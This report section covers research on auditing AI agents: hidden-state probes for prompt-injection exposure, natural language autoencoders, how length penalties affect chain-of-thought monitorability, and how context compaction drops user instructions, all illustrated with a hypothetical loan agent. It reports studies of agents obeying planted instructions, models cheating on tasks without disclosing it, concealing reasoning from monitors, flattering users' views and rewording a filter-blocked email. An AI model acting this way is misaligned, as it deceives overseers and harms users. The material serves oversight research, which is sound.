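### Rebuilt prompts can leak the verdict

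Sinha captured some states from the exact text that the model had received, and others from prompts that his software reconstructed from fields in the case record. In early runs, the capture prompts included the proposed tool call and information about the attack. The probes could pick up the answer from the prompt, so their scores were too high. Sinha caught the mistake because every state had a record of the prompt that produced it.

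When an auditor replays the original tokens, the verdict can't affect hidden states at earlier positions, because those positions can't attend to later ones. But a prompt rebuilt from a case file might place the verdict earlier. If the lender's record begins with "Status: rejected" and the auditor's software copies that line above the loan file, every later hidden state may reflect the rejection. A probe will then seem to predict the verdict before the model has processed any of the criteria.

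Reconstruction doesn't always distort the result. In a separate test of whether an attack was present, the probe scored 0.999 on reconstructed prompts and 1.000 on exact ones. But an attack's presence is easy to detect, so this is only weak evidence that reconstruction preserves subtler readings.

### Why other studies disagree

Other studies from 2026 reach very different conclusions about such probes, partly because they test for different things. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, tested whether probes could detect exposure to planted instructions in eight models, the largest with 2.8 trillion weights. The best probes scored between 0.934 and 0.979 on attacks, tasks and system prompts absent from training. A case counted as positive if the latest tool result contained an attack, whether or not the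 agent obeyed it.

When the researchers searched for attacks that did succeed against Qwen3-8B, the probe still scored 0.999. A model's states can therefore clearly indicate an attack even when it succeeds. The signal is still useful for defense: on one model, adding a short warning to the reasoning whenever the probe fired cut the attack success rate from 34.6% to zero.

Even a near-perfect score for presence can be misleading. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, put a malicious banner on screenshots of web pages, and their probe distinguished these from clean screenshots with a score of 0.998. But the probe was mostly detecting a banner with writing on it. It could tell the malicious banner from a plain colored rectangle (0.990) and, less reliably, from a harmless instruction (0.718), but not from a banner with gibberish of the same length (0.489).

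That test used only 20 attacked screenshots, so the 0.718 is imprecise. Dong and colleagues found that probes rely less on shortcuts when trained on more data, but more data won't remove a cue that every attack shares.

A probe can also fail because the model hasn't decided yet. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, replayed agents exactly up to the point where they read an attack, then let each one continue several times. Let p be the share of continuations from one such point in which the agent obeys, and p̄ the average of p over all the cases. The share of the outcome that is already fixed when the agent reads the attack is

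V = (variance of p across cases) / p̄(1 − p̄).

V is 1 if each case ends the same way every time, and 0 if every case is equally uncertain. For Qwen3-8B it was 0.91 when the model acted without written reasoning and 0.62 when it reasoned first. In the banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning resolved 36% of the remaining uncertainty, and the first 70% resolved 62%. No probe can predict what is still undecided when it reads the model's state. Sinha's agents didn't have this problem because they always took the most probable next token, so the prompt determined their actions.

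Jia and colleagues also found that, early in the reasoning, probes did no better than a text classifier. But the text does not always show a decision either. In one case, the agent was halfway through its reasoning and had not mentioned the planted instruction or a password. Six language models that monitored the reasoning all rated the risk near zero, yet the original run and all four continuations from that halfway point changed the user's password, as the attacker wanted.

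The choice of training cases also matters in these studies. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained probes on ordinary tool use and tested them under attack. In one condition with Qwen2.5-14B, three simple measures of the model's uncertainty outperformed the probe.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports better results for probes for sabotage by agents with a secret side task. Its negative examples include steps from the same run before the agent starts on the secret task. The agent already has its secret instructions during those steps, so a probe that detected only the instructions would wrongly flag those steps and score badly.

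### Turning a state into a sentence

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect, whereas a natural language autoencoder describes a hidden state in English without anyone choosing a property in advance. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built these systems from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns a hidden state h into a few short passages of text. The other, the reconstructor, estimates the state from that text alone. Training reduces the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² between the original state and the estimate ĥ.

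This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries that Anthropic's model Claude had written. The finished systems for three Claude models recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the states, each at a single layer.

In one test that resembles an audit, the researchers required Claude Opus 4.6 to use a tool for a calculation whose answer was 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. Attribution graphs, which trace how internal features contribute to an answer, supported this account.

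The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change what the model did. Before Claude wrote the second line of a couplet, the descriptions indicated a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the results to shift the model's hidden state. Claude changed its rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

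However, the descriptions often contain invented details. Sinha applied a released verbalizer to Qwen's states, and the description for one clean calendar task mentioned checking a savings balance, which had nothing to do with the task. In a loan audit, the same sentence would look like a finding. A classifier trained on the descriptions scored only 0.570 at predicting whether Qwen would obey, or 0.704 with three descriptions of each state.

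Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, compared the output of four released systems with the source texts. Between 76% and 93% of the assertions were unsupported or false. These are not error rates for claims about the model's reasoning, because an assertion with no support in the text might still correctly describe something the model inferred. Another model could also use the descriptions to answer questions about the text, such as its topic, with 79% to 86% accuracy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at neighboring positions, and confirming them by other methods.

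False details survive because training hardly penalizes them. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) altered individual claims in descriptions of Qwen's states and detected an effect on the reconstruction for only about 2% of the specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test misses some effects. But when altering a detail doesn't affect the reconstruction, training doesn't penalize the verbalizer for getting that detail wrong.

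Better reconstruction wouldn't solve the whole problem, because a sentence can contain enough information to identify a state without describing what the state does (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*).

A description may also come partly from the verbalizer's own processing, as *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns, but that processing can't account for the whole description. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested three versions of a model, each trained to hint at a secret word. The verbalizer gave a different answer for each version, even though the text was the same.

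The evidence on whether the descriptions help investigators is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they helped an AI agent uncover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behavior that nobody had deliberately trained in. They showed an AI agent a transcript and asked whether an edit to the prompt would change what the model did. The agent predicted no better with the descriptions, or with either of two other tools for reading states, than with the transcript alone. For edits that did change the behavior, the descriptions stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

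### What an auditor should require

Suppose a probe or a description suggests that the model rejected the loan applicant because of age. The auditor should first check where in the text the reading was taken. A model that reasons in writing may not have decided by the end of the loan file, and a probe applied after the word "rejected" can just pick up that word. To find where the outcome settles, the auditor can cut the recorded reasoning at several points and let the model continue from each, as Jia and colleagues did. This locates the decision but doesn't reveal its cause, because even a model that applies the rules properly will reject an applicant with $12,000 in savings from every starting point.

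The auditor also needs suitable comparison cases. If the rejected applicants are mostly over 50 and the approved ones mostly under 40, a probe that separates the groups may be detecting only age. It is better to compare applicants of similar age and finances whom the model treated differently. Likewise, if descriptions mention age just as often for approved applicants in their fifties, the mention isn't evidence about this rejection.

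To test whether the hidden states add anything to the text, the auditor should train a baseline classifier on the text of the same loan files and reasoning, up to the same position, and compare its predictions with the probe's. If the two do equally well, the probe's accuracy is not evidence of a hidden reason.

To show that the model used the information, the auditor has to intervene, because none of these checks shows it. The simplest intervention is to edit the file. Karvonen and colleagues studied a coding question where Gemma, a Google model, misstated a function's range in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed two misleading parameters, it made that error in only 1 of 30. The auditor could likewise change the applicant's age from 58 to 38, leave everything else unchanged and run the model repeatedly.

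Editing the file can show that age matters, but not that the model used it at the position in question. To show that, the auditor has to change the hidden state at that position during a replay. Šekrst and Geld describe a case where Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced an internal feature for Texas with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. In the loan case, the auditor could insert the hidden state from the edited file and let the model write a new verdict. A random change of the same size serves as a control, since any large disturbance might alter the verdict.

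This applicant's low savings and age might each be enough for a rejection. If so, changing only the age would leave the verdict the same and make age look irrelevant. The auditor should therefore repeat the test with the savings raised to $15,000, so that the applicant meets every rule. If the model then approves the application at 38 but still rejects it at 58, age is affecting the decision.

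## Do shorter chains of thought hide what a monitor needs?

An auditor who can't replay a model depends on the model's written reasoning. So do many monitors, which have to judge a model's behavior while it is still running. But every token of that reasoning takes time and money to generate, so developers often train models to write less.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker et al., 2026) treats the chain of thought as an intermediate representation, like a hidden state except that people can read it. Training shapes this text to produce outputs that earn a high reward, but a monitor uses it for a different purpose, such as predicting whether the output will be harmful. This works only if the text that helps the model answer also contains what the monitor needs.

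### What a length penalty rewards

Suppose the lender lets its model waive the savings rule for applicants who have at least $10,000 and a secure income. The applicant with $12,000 might qualify. Before any training for brevity, the model writes:

> Income and credit score pass. Savings are $12,000, below the $15,000 minimum but enough for a waiver. The applicant is 58 and may retire before repaying the loan, so no waiver. Reject.

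After the training, it writes:

> Income and credit score pass. Savings are $12,000, below the $15,000 minimum. Reject.

Both versions reach the same verdict, and everything in the short one is true. But only the long one shows that the applicant's age decided the case, so a monitor checking for age discrimination would flag the long version and probably not the short one.

The training reward that Anwar and colleagues used shows why a model might drop the sentence about age. The model answers each question eight times, and each correct response earns one point. If all eight are correct, any response longer than the median loses

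(its length − median length) / (longest length − median length).

If the median response is 500 tokens and the longest is 900, a 700-token response loses half a point and the 900-token one loses a whole point. The reward for correctness discourages cutting text that the model needs to get the answer right, but nothing discourages cutting a sentence that doesn't affect the verdict, even if a monitor needs it.

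An auditor can't tell from the short version whether the model still takes age into account. The model may do so without writing it down, or it may have stopped considering waivers at all, in which case the text hides nothing. Replay is also less helpful here because the model never wrote the sentence about age, so the auditor has no obvious position in the text to check for that step.

### Training a model to write less

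Anwar and colleagues used this reward to train GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, on graduate-level science questions. After 200 training steps, its median chain of thought on such questions had shrunk from 681 tokens to 230.

They then had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, judge the chains using a method from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). The judge gives each chain a score from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and another for coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output). The monitorability score is the square root of their product.

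| Test | Monitorability before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps | Accuracy before | Accuracy after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 | 50.4% | 44.3% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 | 77.9% | 58.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (14 subjects) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 | 78.6% | 75.5% |

The loss of monitorability is modest. The model cut about two-thirds of its text on the science questions, but its monitorability score there fell by 8%. Much of what it cut was probably repetition or detail the judge didn't rate as necessary.

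The model lost 19 percentage points on AIME, though Anwar and colleagues describe the effect on accuracy as slight. The drop suggests that the model had stopped doing some of the reasoning missing from the text, rather than doing all of it without writing it out.

One example is a ten-option multiple-choice question about neural networks. The compressed model wrote that many of the statements were false, that H was true, and that the answer was therefore H. After the researchers applied their remedy, the model chose H again but went through the options one by one, noting for instance that networks can also train on small datasets. A monitor can't tell from the compressed version whether the model ever considered the other nine options.

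### Rewarding information about the output

The remedy is a further round of training that rewards the model for writing chains that are informative about its output. If X is the prompt, Z the chain of thought and O the output, the quantity to increase is

I(O;Z|X) = H(O|X) − H(O|X,Z).

This is how much reading the chain reduces the uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt. To estimate it, the researchers have the model write several chains and outputs for the same prompt, then calculate how probable each output would be after each of the chains. The reward for a chain is

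log(probability of its output after this chain / average probability of that output after all the chains),

divided by the length of the output. Suppose the model writes four chains about one loan file, and one of them ends in an approval. If that approval has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of the others, the average is 0.35 and the logarithm is about 1.2 bits. If all four chains were just "Check the criteria, then decide", the approval would be equally probable after each, and the reward would be zero.

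Anwar and colleagues also cap the reward so that training concentrates on the least informative chains. They limit how much the model can change the outputs that follow a given chain, which discourages it from earning the reward by giving familiar wording a new meaning.

This objective differs from the information bottleneck, which penalises detail about the input and rewards information about the correct answer. It doesn't penalise detail, and it concerns the model's actual output, whether or not that output is correct. The length penalty resembles the bottleneck more closely, because it penalises longer text and rewards correct answers.

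The bottleneck's representation depends only on the input, so it can't give someone who already knows the input any more information about the answer. A chain of thought can be informative even to that person because the model chooses its words partly at random and then bases its output on them.

This reward doesn't always favor chains that explain the model's decision, which is what auditors need. If the model always rejects a particular applicant in the same words, the prompt already determines the output. H(O|X) is then zero, so no chain earns a reward, however well it explains the rejection. A chain that states the verdict without giving a reason can also earn a reward. Anwar and colleagues tested for this by deleting copied answers from the chains, and the monitorability scores hardly changed.

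### How much the remedy recovered

Applied to the model with 200 steps of compression, the remedy recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability on GPQA-Diamond while keeping 80.2% of the token savings. The chains were still less than half their original length. The remedy recovered 42.4% of the loss on MMLU-Pro while keeping 82.2% of the savings, and 23.6% on AIME while keeping 72.5%.

On GPQA-Diamond, this is an improvement of about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two other judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, found an improvement of about the same size, so the result doesn't depend on one judge's preferences. But all three used the same rubric, so any weakness in it would affect all their scores.

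The researchers also trained a comparison model that was rewarded for every extra token of reasoning, regardless of content. They describe it as competitive with their method in the compression experiment. So although their method works there, the experiment gives little reason to think that rewarding information works better than undoing some of the compression.

The evidence for the information reward is stronger on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests used to test a smaller model. A monitor read part of the chain and predicted whether the response would be safe. With the information reward, the monitor's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe responses, rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, while the average chain shrank from 482 tokens to 429. The reward for length produced longer chains, averaging 499 tokens, but a balanced accuracy of only 58.6%, so length doesn't determine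 how useful a chain is to a monitor.

### A complete argument may not be the real reason

The judge reads the chain but has no access to the computation behind it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* separates its scores from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning. For example, a judge who didn't know about the waiver would probably give the short loan chain full marks for coverage, because failing the savings rule is enough to justify a rejection. A chain can also lose marks for skipping arithmetic that no monitor would need.

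Anwar and colleagues ran one test that comes closer to measuring faithfulness. Like Jia and colleagues, they let the model continue from successive points in its reasoning and checked whether any passage changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. On GPQA-Diamond, fewer than half of the original model's chains (41.9%) contained such a passage. The share was 37.4% after compression and 41.9% after the remedy. These differences are well within the margin of error of about seven points either way.

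### Tests where researchers know the reason

To find out whether a chain of thought reveals the reason for an answer, researchers need cases where they already know the reason. One way to create such cases is to add something to a prompt and measure how much the model's answers change, as Guan, Wang and colleagues do in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a set of evaluations that OpenAI published in December 2025.

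For example, researchers might give the model a four-option question with a hint that a professor chose D. Suppose the model chooses D 85% of the time with the hint and 25% without it. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71% of the D answers. A monitor that reads the chains should detect the hint's influence in at least 71% of these answers, and earns the full sensitivity score if it does. The overall score, called g-mean², multiplies sensitivity by the share of uninfluenced cases that the monitor does not flag. For planted hints, that share combines the results with and without the hint. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about 0.25.

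Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, but they varied length mainly by changing how much effort the models put into reasoning. This differs from training a model to write less about the same work, because a model that reasons for longer also has more reasoning to report. They do name length penalties as one reason monitorability might decline.

Their results suggest that a developer can often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model performs about as well and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power in total. They call this extra computation a monitorability tax. Monitoring also improved when the model was asked follow-up questions and the monitor could see its reasoning about them. For an audit, however, that reasoning would be a new account written after the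 decision.

### Length penalties that did little harm

The most direct test of length penalties mostly points the other way. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion weights on competition mathematics. They compared three kinds of pressure:

- ThinkPrune cuts responses off at a fixed length, so an answer that comes too late earns nothing.
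- L1 states a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it in either direction. The researchers tested targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.
- A group length penalty rewards responses for being shorter than the model's other responses to the same problem.

In one test, the prompt or a tool result revealed the user's views, and the monitor had to detect whether the model had adjusted its answer to please them. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, even though some wrote chains 70% shorter. The shortest chains still opened with a summary of the user's profile and related the answer to it. A reason like this takes only one sentence, so it fits in a short chain.

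The other test used medical exam questions with an added sentence that favored a wrong answer, for instance by stating that most colleagues believed it. Most of the trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. But with L1's 512-token target, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2, and the 4-billion-weight Qwen model's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

At this target, the models obscured the reason in two ways. An 8-billion-weight Qwen model often left it out. Among its answers that matched the planted suggestion, the monitor classified the suggestion as ignored in 40%, up from 6% before training. The smaller Qwen model more often mentioned the suggestion but presented it as agreeing with a medical argument, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". This happened in 37% of cases, up from 11%. The loan model might similarly write that savings are too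 low and that the applicant's age also calls for caution. The record would still mention age, but an auditor would have little reason to treat it as the cause.

The loss depended more on how far training had shortened the chains than on how long they ended up. With the 512-token target, the third model, Olmo, wrote longer chains than the larger Qwen model did after ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 to Qwen's 0.83. An auditor therefore can't judge a chain by its token count alone, and also needs to know how much the model wrote before the developer shortened its reasoning.

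Other studies have also produced conflicting results. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by MacDermott and colleagues in which a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, although some models learned to avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. They also cite 2026 work by Kaufmann and colleagues in which a penalty on chains above a set length reduced monitorability in simple artificial tasks.

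### Can the reasoning predict other decisions?

Length penalties did more damage to faithfulness. Researchers can't observe a model's reasoning directly, so Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested whether a chain helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar case. In six of their seven tasks, the model predicted something about a person from a description, such as income or whether a patient has diabetes, which makes them fairly close to the loan case. The observers were other language models. If a is their accuracy, the score is

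(a with the chain − a without it) / (1 − a without it).

For example, if the chain raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it provides a third of the possible improvement.

This score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and training method. With L1, Olmo wrote chains about 70% shorter, and its score fell from 38% to around 21%. But scores fell mainly because the trained models answered less consistently. A model that can answer the same case differently each time is hard to predict, however good its explanations are. Changes in the score correlated strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) and only weakly with changes in length (0.46). One method shortened the larger Qwen model's chains by 65% and slightly improved its score.

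In the diabetes task, the original Olmo model based its answers almost entirely on glucose, and glucose appeared in its chains as the deciding factor. After L1 training with the 1,000-token target, glucose still appeared in the chains as the main risk factor, but the model's answers no longer followed it reliably. Similarly, savings could still appear as the reason in a loan model's chains while the model treated applicants with the same savings differently.

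The more worrying result for an auditor is that reading the chain made the observers less accurate when the difference between two cases changed the model's answer. The loss was 2 to 3 percentage points even before the length training, and the training added another 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 combinations. For example, the original Olmo model answered "no" for one patient and "yes" for another who differed only in genetic risk. Its chain for the first patient discounted genetic risk and cited glucose, so all three observers wrongly expected another "no". An auditor who asks whether the lender's model would have approved the same applicant at 38 is asking this kind of question, and the written reasoning may suggest the wrong answer.

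### Decisions that need no written reasoning

A model can also leave out its reasons when nobody has trained it to be brief. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating on tasks tried to cheat, often without reasoning about it in the chain of thought. Guan and colleagues saw something similar when models falsely claimed to have completed an impossible task. They point out that a model can tell such a simple lie without written reasoning.

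*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) criticises existing tests for not separating a model's tendency to write out its reasoning from its need to do so. The need is more dependable, because a model that can't solve a problem without writing out the steps has to include them in some form. Comparing three figures with three thresholds and denying a waiver because of age are easier tasks, so a loan model that currently explains these steps may not need to. A length penalty would then be more likely to remove the explanations.

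Models also seem to need written reasoning less as they improve. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report that better pretraining and some architecture changes help models reason without a chain of thought. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale, though they describe their measures as imperfect proxies. OpenAI found in its own evaluations that Astra's chains of thought contain less incriminating information about its misbehavior than those of earlier models, according to company documentation quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make AI agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. None of these findings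 isolates the effect of shorter reasoning.

A lender can measure that effect on its own model before using it. It could edit the applicant's age in files that might qualify for a waiver to find those where age affects the verdict. It could then count how often age appears as a reason in the chains for those files, before and after the training that shortens the chains. If age appears less often but still affects the verdicts, the training has removed evidence that an auditor would need.

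## What do summarised histories and logs leave for an investigator?

A lender might give an AI agent a whole day of loan applications. The agent reads each file, looks up credit scores, writes its reasoning and sends letters. All this text accumulates until it no longer fits in the model's context window, the most text the model can take as input. The software that runs the agent then replaces the history with a shorter version, which is called context compaction.

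Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*:

1. After each step, the software compares the number of tokens in the context with a limit, typically 90% to 95% of the window.
2. When the total reaches the limit, the software asks the model to summarize its work so far.
3. The model continues in a fresh context that contains its standing instructions, the summary and a request to carry on.
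4. When that context fills up, the model writes a new summary from the old one and whatever has happened since.

Suppose a loan officer tells the agent in the morning not to consider age when deciding whether to waive the savings rule. By the afternoon, the software has compacted the history twice, and the latest summary leaves out the instruction. The agent then denies a waiver to the 58-year-old applicant with $12,000 in savings because the applicant may retire before repaying the loan. The agent no longer has the instruction, but an investigator can still find it if the lender kept the original history.

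### Questions that a summary can't answer

In *KVMEM*, Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a simple argument for why no summary is safe for every purpose. Let C(H) be the summary of a history H. There are fewer possible summaries than possible histories, so some different histories must share a summary:

C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂.

For example, the officer might have given the instruction about age in H₁ but not in H₂, while both summaries read "Processed 40 applications under the three lending rules. Continue with number 41." Neither the model nor an investigator with unlimited skill could tell from the summary alone whether the officer gave the instruction.

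Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, work out how long a summary must be to answer a set of questions at a given error rate. They compare compaction to a game in which one person sees the data and sends a single message to another, who learns the question only after the message arrives. They prove that the shortest summary that works is as long as the shortest message that works, so the results mathematicians have built up over decades of studying such messages also apply to summaries.

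The model has to choose what to keep in a summary before anyone has asked a question. Suppose the agent has checked 1,000 applicants, each equally likely to meet the savings rule or not. A summary needs 1,000 bits to record without error whether each applicant met the rule. If one wrong answer in ten is acceptable, it still needs at least 531 bits, because an answer that is right nine times in ten carries about 0.53 bits of information. A summary that gives only the number of applicants who met the rule needs 10 bits.

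Real summaries lose far more than these limits require. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it they would use the result only to check whether particular items were on the list. After compaction, the answers were little better than guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this task, made far fewer errors at the same size. The officer's instruction is only one sentence long, so a summary that omits it probably had room for it.

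### Which instructions disappear

Salle and colleagues measured how often summaries omit rules. They gave agents a working program and its documentation, and asked them to write new source code that behaved the same way. The first message contained three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The rules appeared nowhere else, so after compaction an agent could see a rule only if the summary repeated it. A separate model checked each summary for the rules.

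Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, and 80% omitted all three. The average was 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6, whose summaries never omitted all three. The summary prompt had asked for "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist".

These averages include rules that an earlier summary had already dropped. Across the models, the first summary in a run lacked 0.92 rules on average, the tenth lacked 1.93 and the thirtieth lacked 2.65. Losses accumulate because the model writes each summary from the previous one, and nothing brings back a missing rule. Part of the rise may also be due to which runs are counted, since only runs with many compactions contribute to the later figures, and those may come mostly from the models that drop more rules anyway.

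A developer who measured only task performance could easily miss this. Salle and colleagues varied how often compaction happened by starting it at different points, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. An agent can read its own files to find out what it has built, but those files don't contain the instruction to stay off the internet.

A missing rule also doesn't prove that compaction caused a violation. Some of the agents cheated, but they had started before the first compaction, when the rules were still in their context. An investigator of the loan agent should therefore check whether any waivers it denied in the morning, before the instruction disappeared, were also denied because of age.

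Salle and colleagues then examined 44 real sessions between people and a coding agent. They used one model to extract 269 constraints that users had set before a compaction, and another to check whether the next summary kept each one. The summaries preserved 81% of the constraints, or about 75% according to a different judge. They lost only 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The officer's instruction about age resembles the last two kinds.

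Other tests found much heavier losses. Salle and colleagues cite a test, mostly of open models, in which only about 17% of users' constraints survived. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) took the standing instructions of 20 coding agents and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 halve their length five times, using the prompt from Anthropic's coding tool. Of the safety rules, 53% remained after one round and 10% after five.

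This was a severe test because five halvings reduce a text to about 3% of its original length, and the researchers cut off anything over the limit before scoring it. The results aren't directly comparable with the 81%, which measures a single compaction of an ordinary working session.

Zerhoudi and colleagues propose sorting the lines before compressing them. Their software copies safety rules and step-by-step procedures unchanged and shortens or drops the rest. Over five rounds, it kept 96% of the safety rules. But that score counts only lines it had classified as safety rules, so losing a rule it failed to recognise would not lower the score.

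Rules that look like ordinary facts are the hardest to recognise. In one of the paper's examples, a medical agent's history includes the line "Patient is allergic to penicillin." The line contains no "never" or "must", but if compaction drops it, the agent may recommend amoxicillin, a related drug. A small OpenAI model recognised only 62% of safety rules in this form. When the researchers instead asked whether removing the line could make some action unsafe, the model recognised 90%.

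### When an agent can do without its reasoning

An agent can often lose its earlier reasoning without doing worse. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) deleted 80% of the paragraphs in an agent's reasoning after each step, but kept its actions and their results. They deleted the paragraphs whose wording a second model scored as most predictable. Over 260 office, coding, security and web tasks, the average reward rose slightly, from 0.699 to 0.718, and the agent read about a quarter fewer tokens.

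The agent seemed to need its old reasoning less when its conclusions also existed elsewhere. When a conclusion was only in the reasoning, the agent went on to derive it again, reason further or change its plan in 67.3% of cases, compared with 36.2% when the conclusion was also in a file, a tool's output or other feedback. This comparison doesn't prove that writing things down caused the difference, but a controlled test supports that explanation. Clearing the reasoning after the agent had saved the relevant code didn't change its final score.

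An investigator needs some of the text that an agent can discard. Once the loan agent has written "waiver denied" in the applicant's file, it can move on to the next applicant without the sentence about retirement, but that sentence is the best evidence of why it denied the waiver. Wang and colleagues' software also writes the shortened reasoning back into the agent's saved history, with a skip marker in place of each deleted paragraph. If the lender keeps no other copy, the investigator can see where paragraphs were deleted but not what they said.

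### What the agent lost and what the investigator lost

Tirmazi and colleagues note that many agents already store the full history, but the model works from the summary because rereading everything is expensive. They calculate that turning an 800,000-token history into a 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 costs $13 and takes at least 26 minutes. Repeating this for every request would be impractical, so agents carry the old summary forward.

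An investigator needs both the full history and the summaries. Each record alone could lead to a wrong conclusion about the applicant's waiver:

| What the lender kept | What the investigator would probably conclude |
|---|---|
| Only the latest summary | Nobody told the agent to ignore age |
| Only the full history | The agent had the instruction and disobeyed it |
| The full history and every summary | The second summary dropped the instruction, so the model didn't have it when it denied the waiver |

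Whether the model ignored an instruction it received or the software removed that instruction affects who is responsible and what the lender should fix. The lender has to save each summary when the model writes it, because a second summary of the same history may use different words and keep different rules. A replay of the decision also has to start from the summary the model received.

Some software lets the agent look up the original history. Salle and colleagues tested a version that saved the full history to a file and told the agent where to find it. This didn't improve scores, and on a test of replicating research papers it lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 0.38 to about 0.24. Developers may therefore see little reason to keep the file for the agent, even though an investigator would need it. If the agent has such a file, the log should show when the agent opened it and which parts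 it read, since the agent could have reread the officer's instruction there.

Chai and colleagues avoid summaries for as long as storage allows. Their system moves older parts of the key-value cache to ordinary memory and disk, then reloads the parts that seem most relevant at each step. On a set of long programming tasks, the agent succeeded 48.4% of the time, compared with 43.8% when it relied on compaction. The model could use only the parts that were loaded, and the full cache on disk, like a full history, doesn't show an investigator which parts those were. The lender would also need a record of what was loaded when the agent denied the waiver.

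### What investigators advise keeping

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the most detailed list of records to keep. It recommends that developers and the companies using their agents keep an activity log, a complete record of what goes into and comes out of every part of the agent. The log includes the model's prompts, any outside material it read, and its written reasoning, responses and actions, along with tool results and safety filter decisions from the surrounding software. By this definition, each compaction summary belongs in the log twice, as an output of the model and as part of its next input.

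They also want records of the model version, the settings and any recent changes to the system. One of their examples is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but the public notices don't explain why the model followed the hidden instructions. To find out, investigators would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the history of changes to Copilot's defenses.

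*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers ways to measure the quality of a log. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and record fidelity is the share of necessary details that each entry preserves. If the loan agent takes 20 relevant actions and the log contains 18, the coverage rate is 90%. If each entry should give the tool, its input, its result, the time and the approver, but gives only the tool and the time, fidelity is 40%. The log would show that the agent looked up a credit score, but not whose score it was or what number came back.

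One missing detail can make a rule impossible to check. If an officer must approve every rejection letter and the log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rule, no matter how many letters the log contains. Nian and colleagues also point out that a log of successful actions can leave out what led up to them. If a filter blocks an email and the agent rewords it and sends it again, the second email looks routine in a log that omits the blocked attempt.

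These measures suit rules that a program can check from recorded actions. Nian and colleagues say the relevant unit is "not every latent model state". But an agent can consider someone's age without calling a tool or sending a message, so even a perfect action log can't show whether age influenced the waiver. To find out, an investigator needs the written reasoning or a way to replay the case with a different age.

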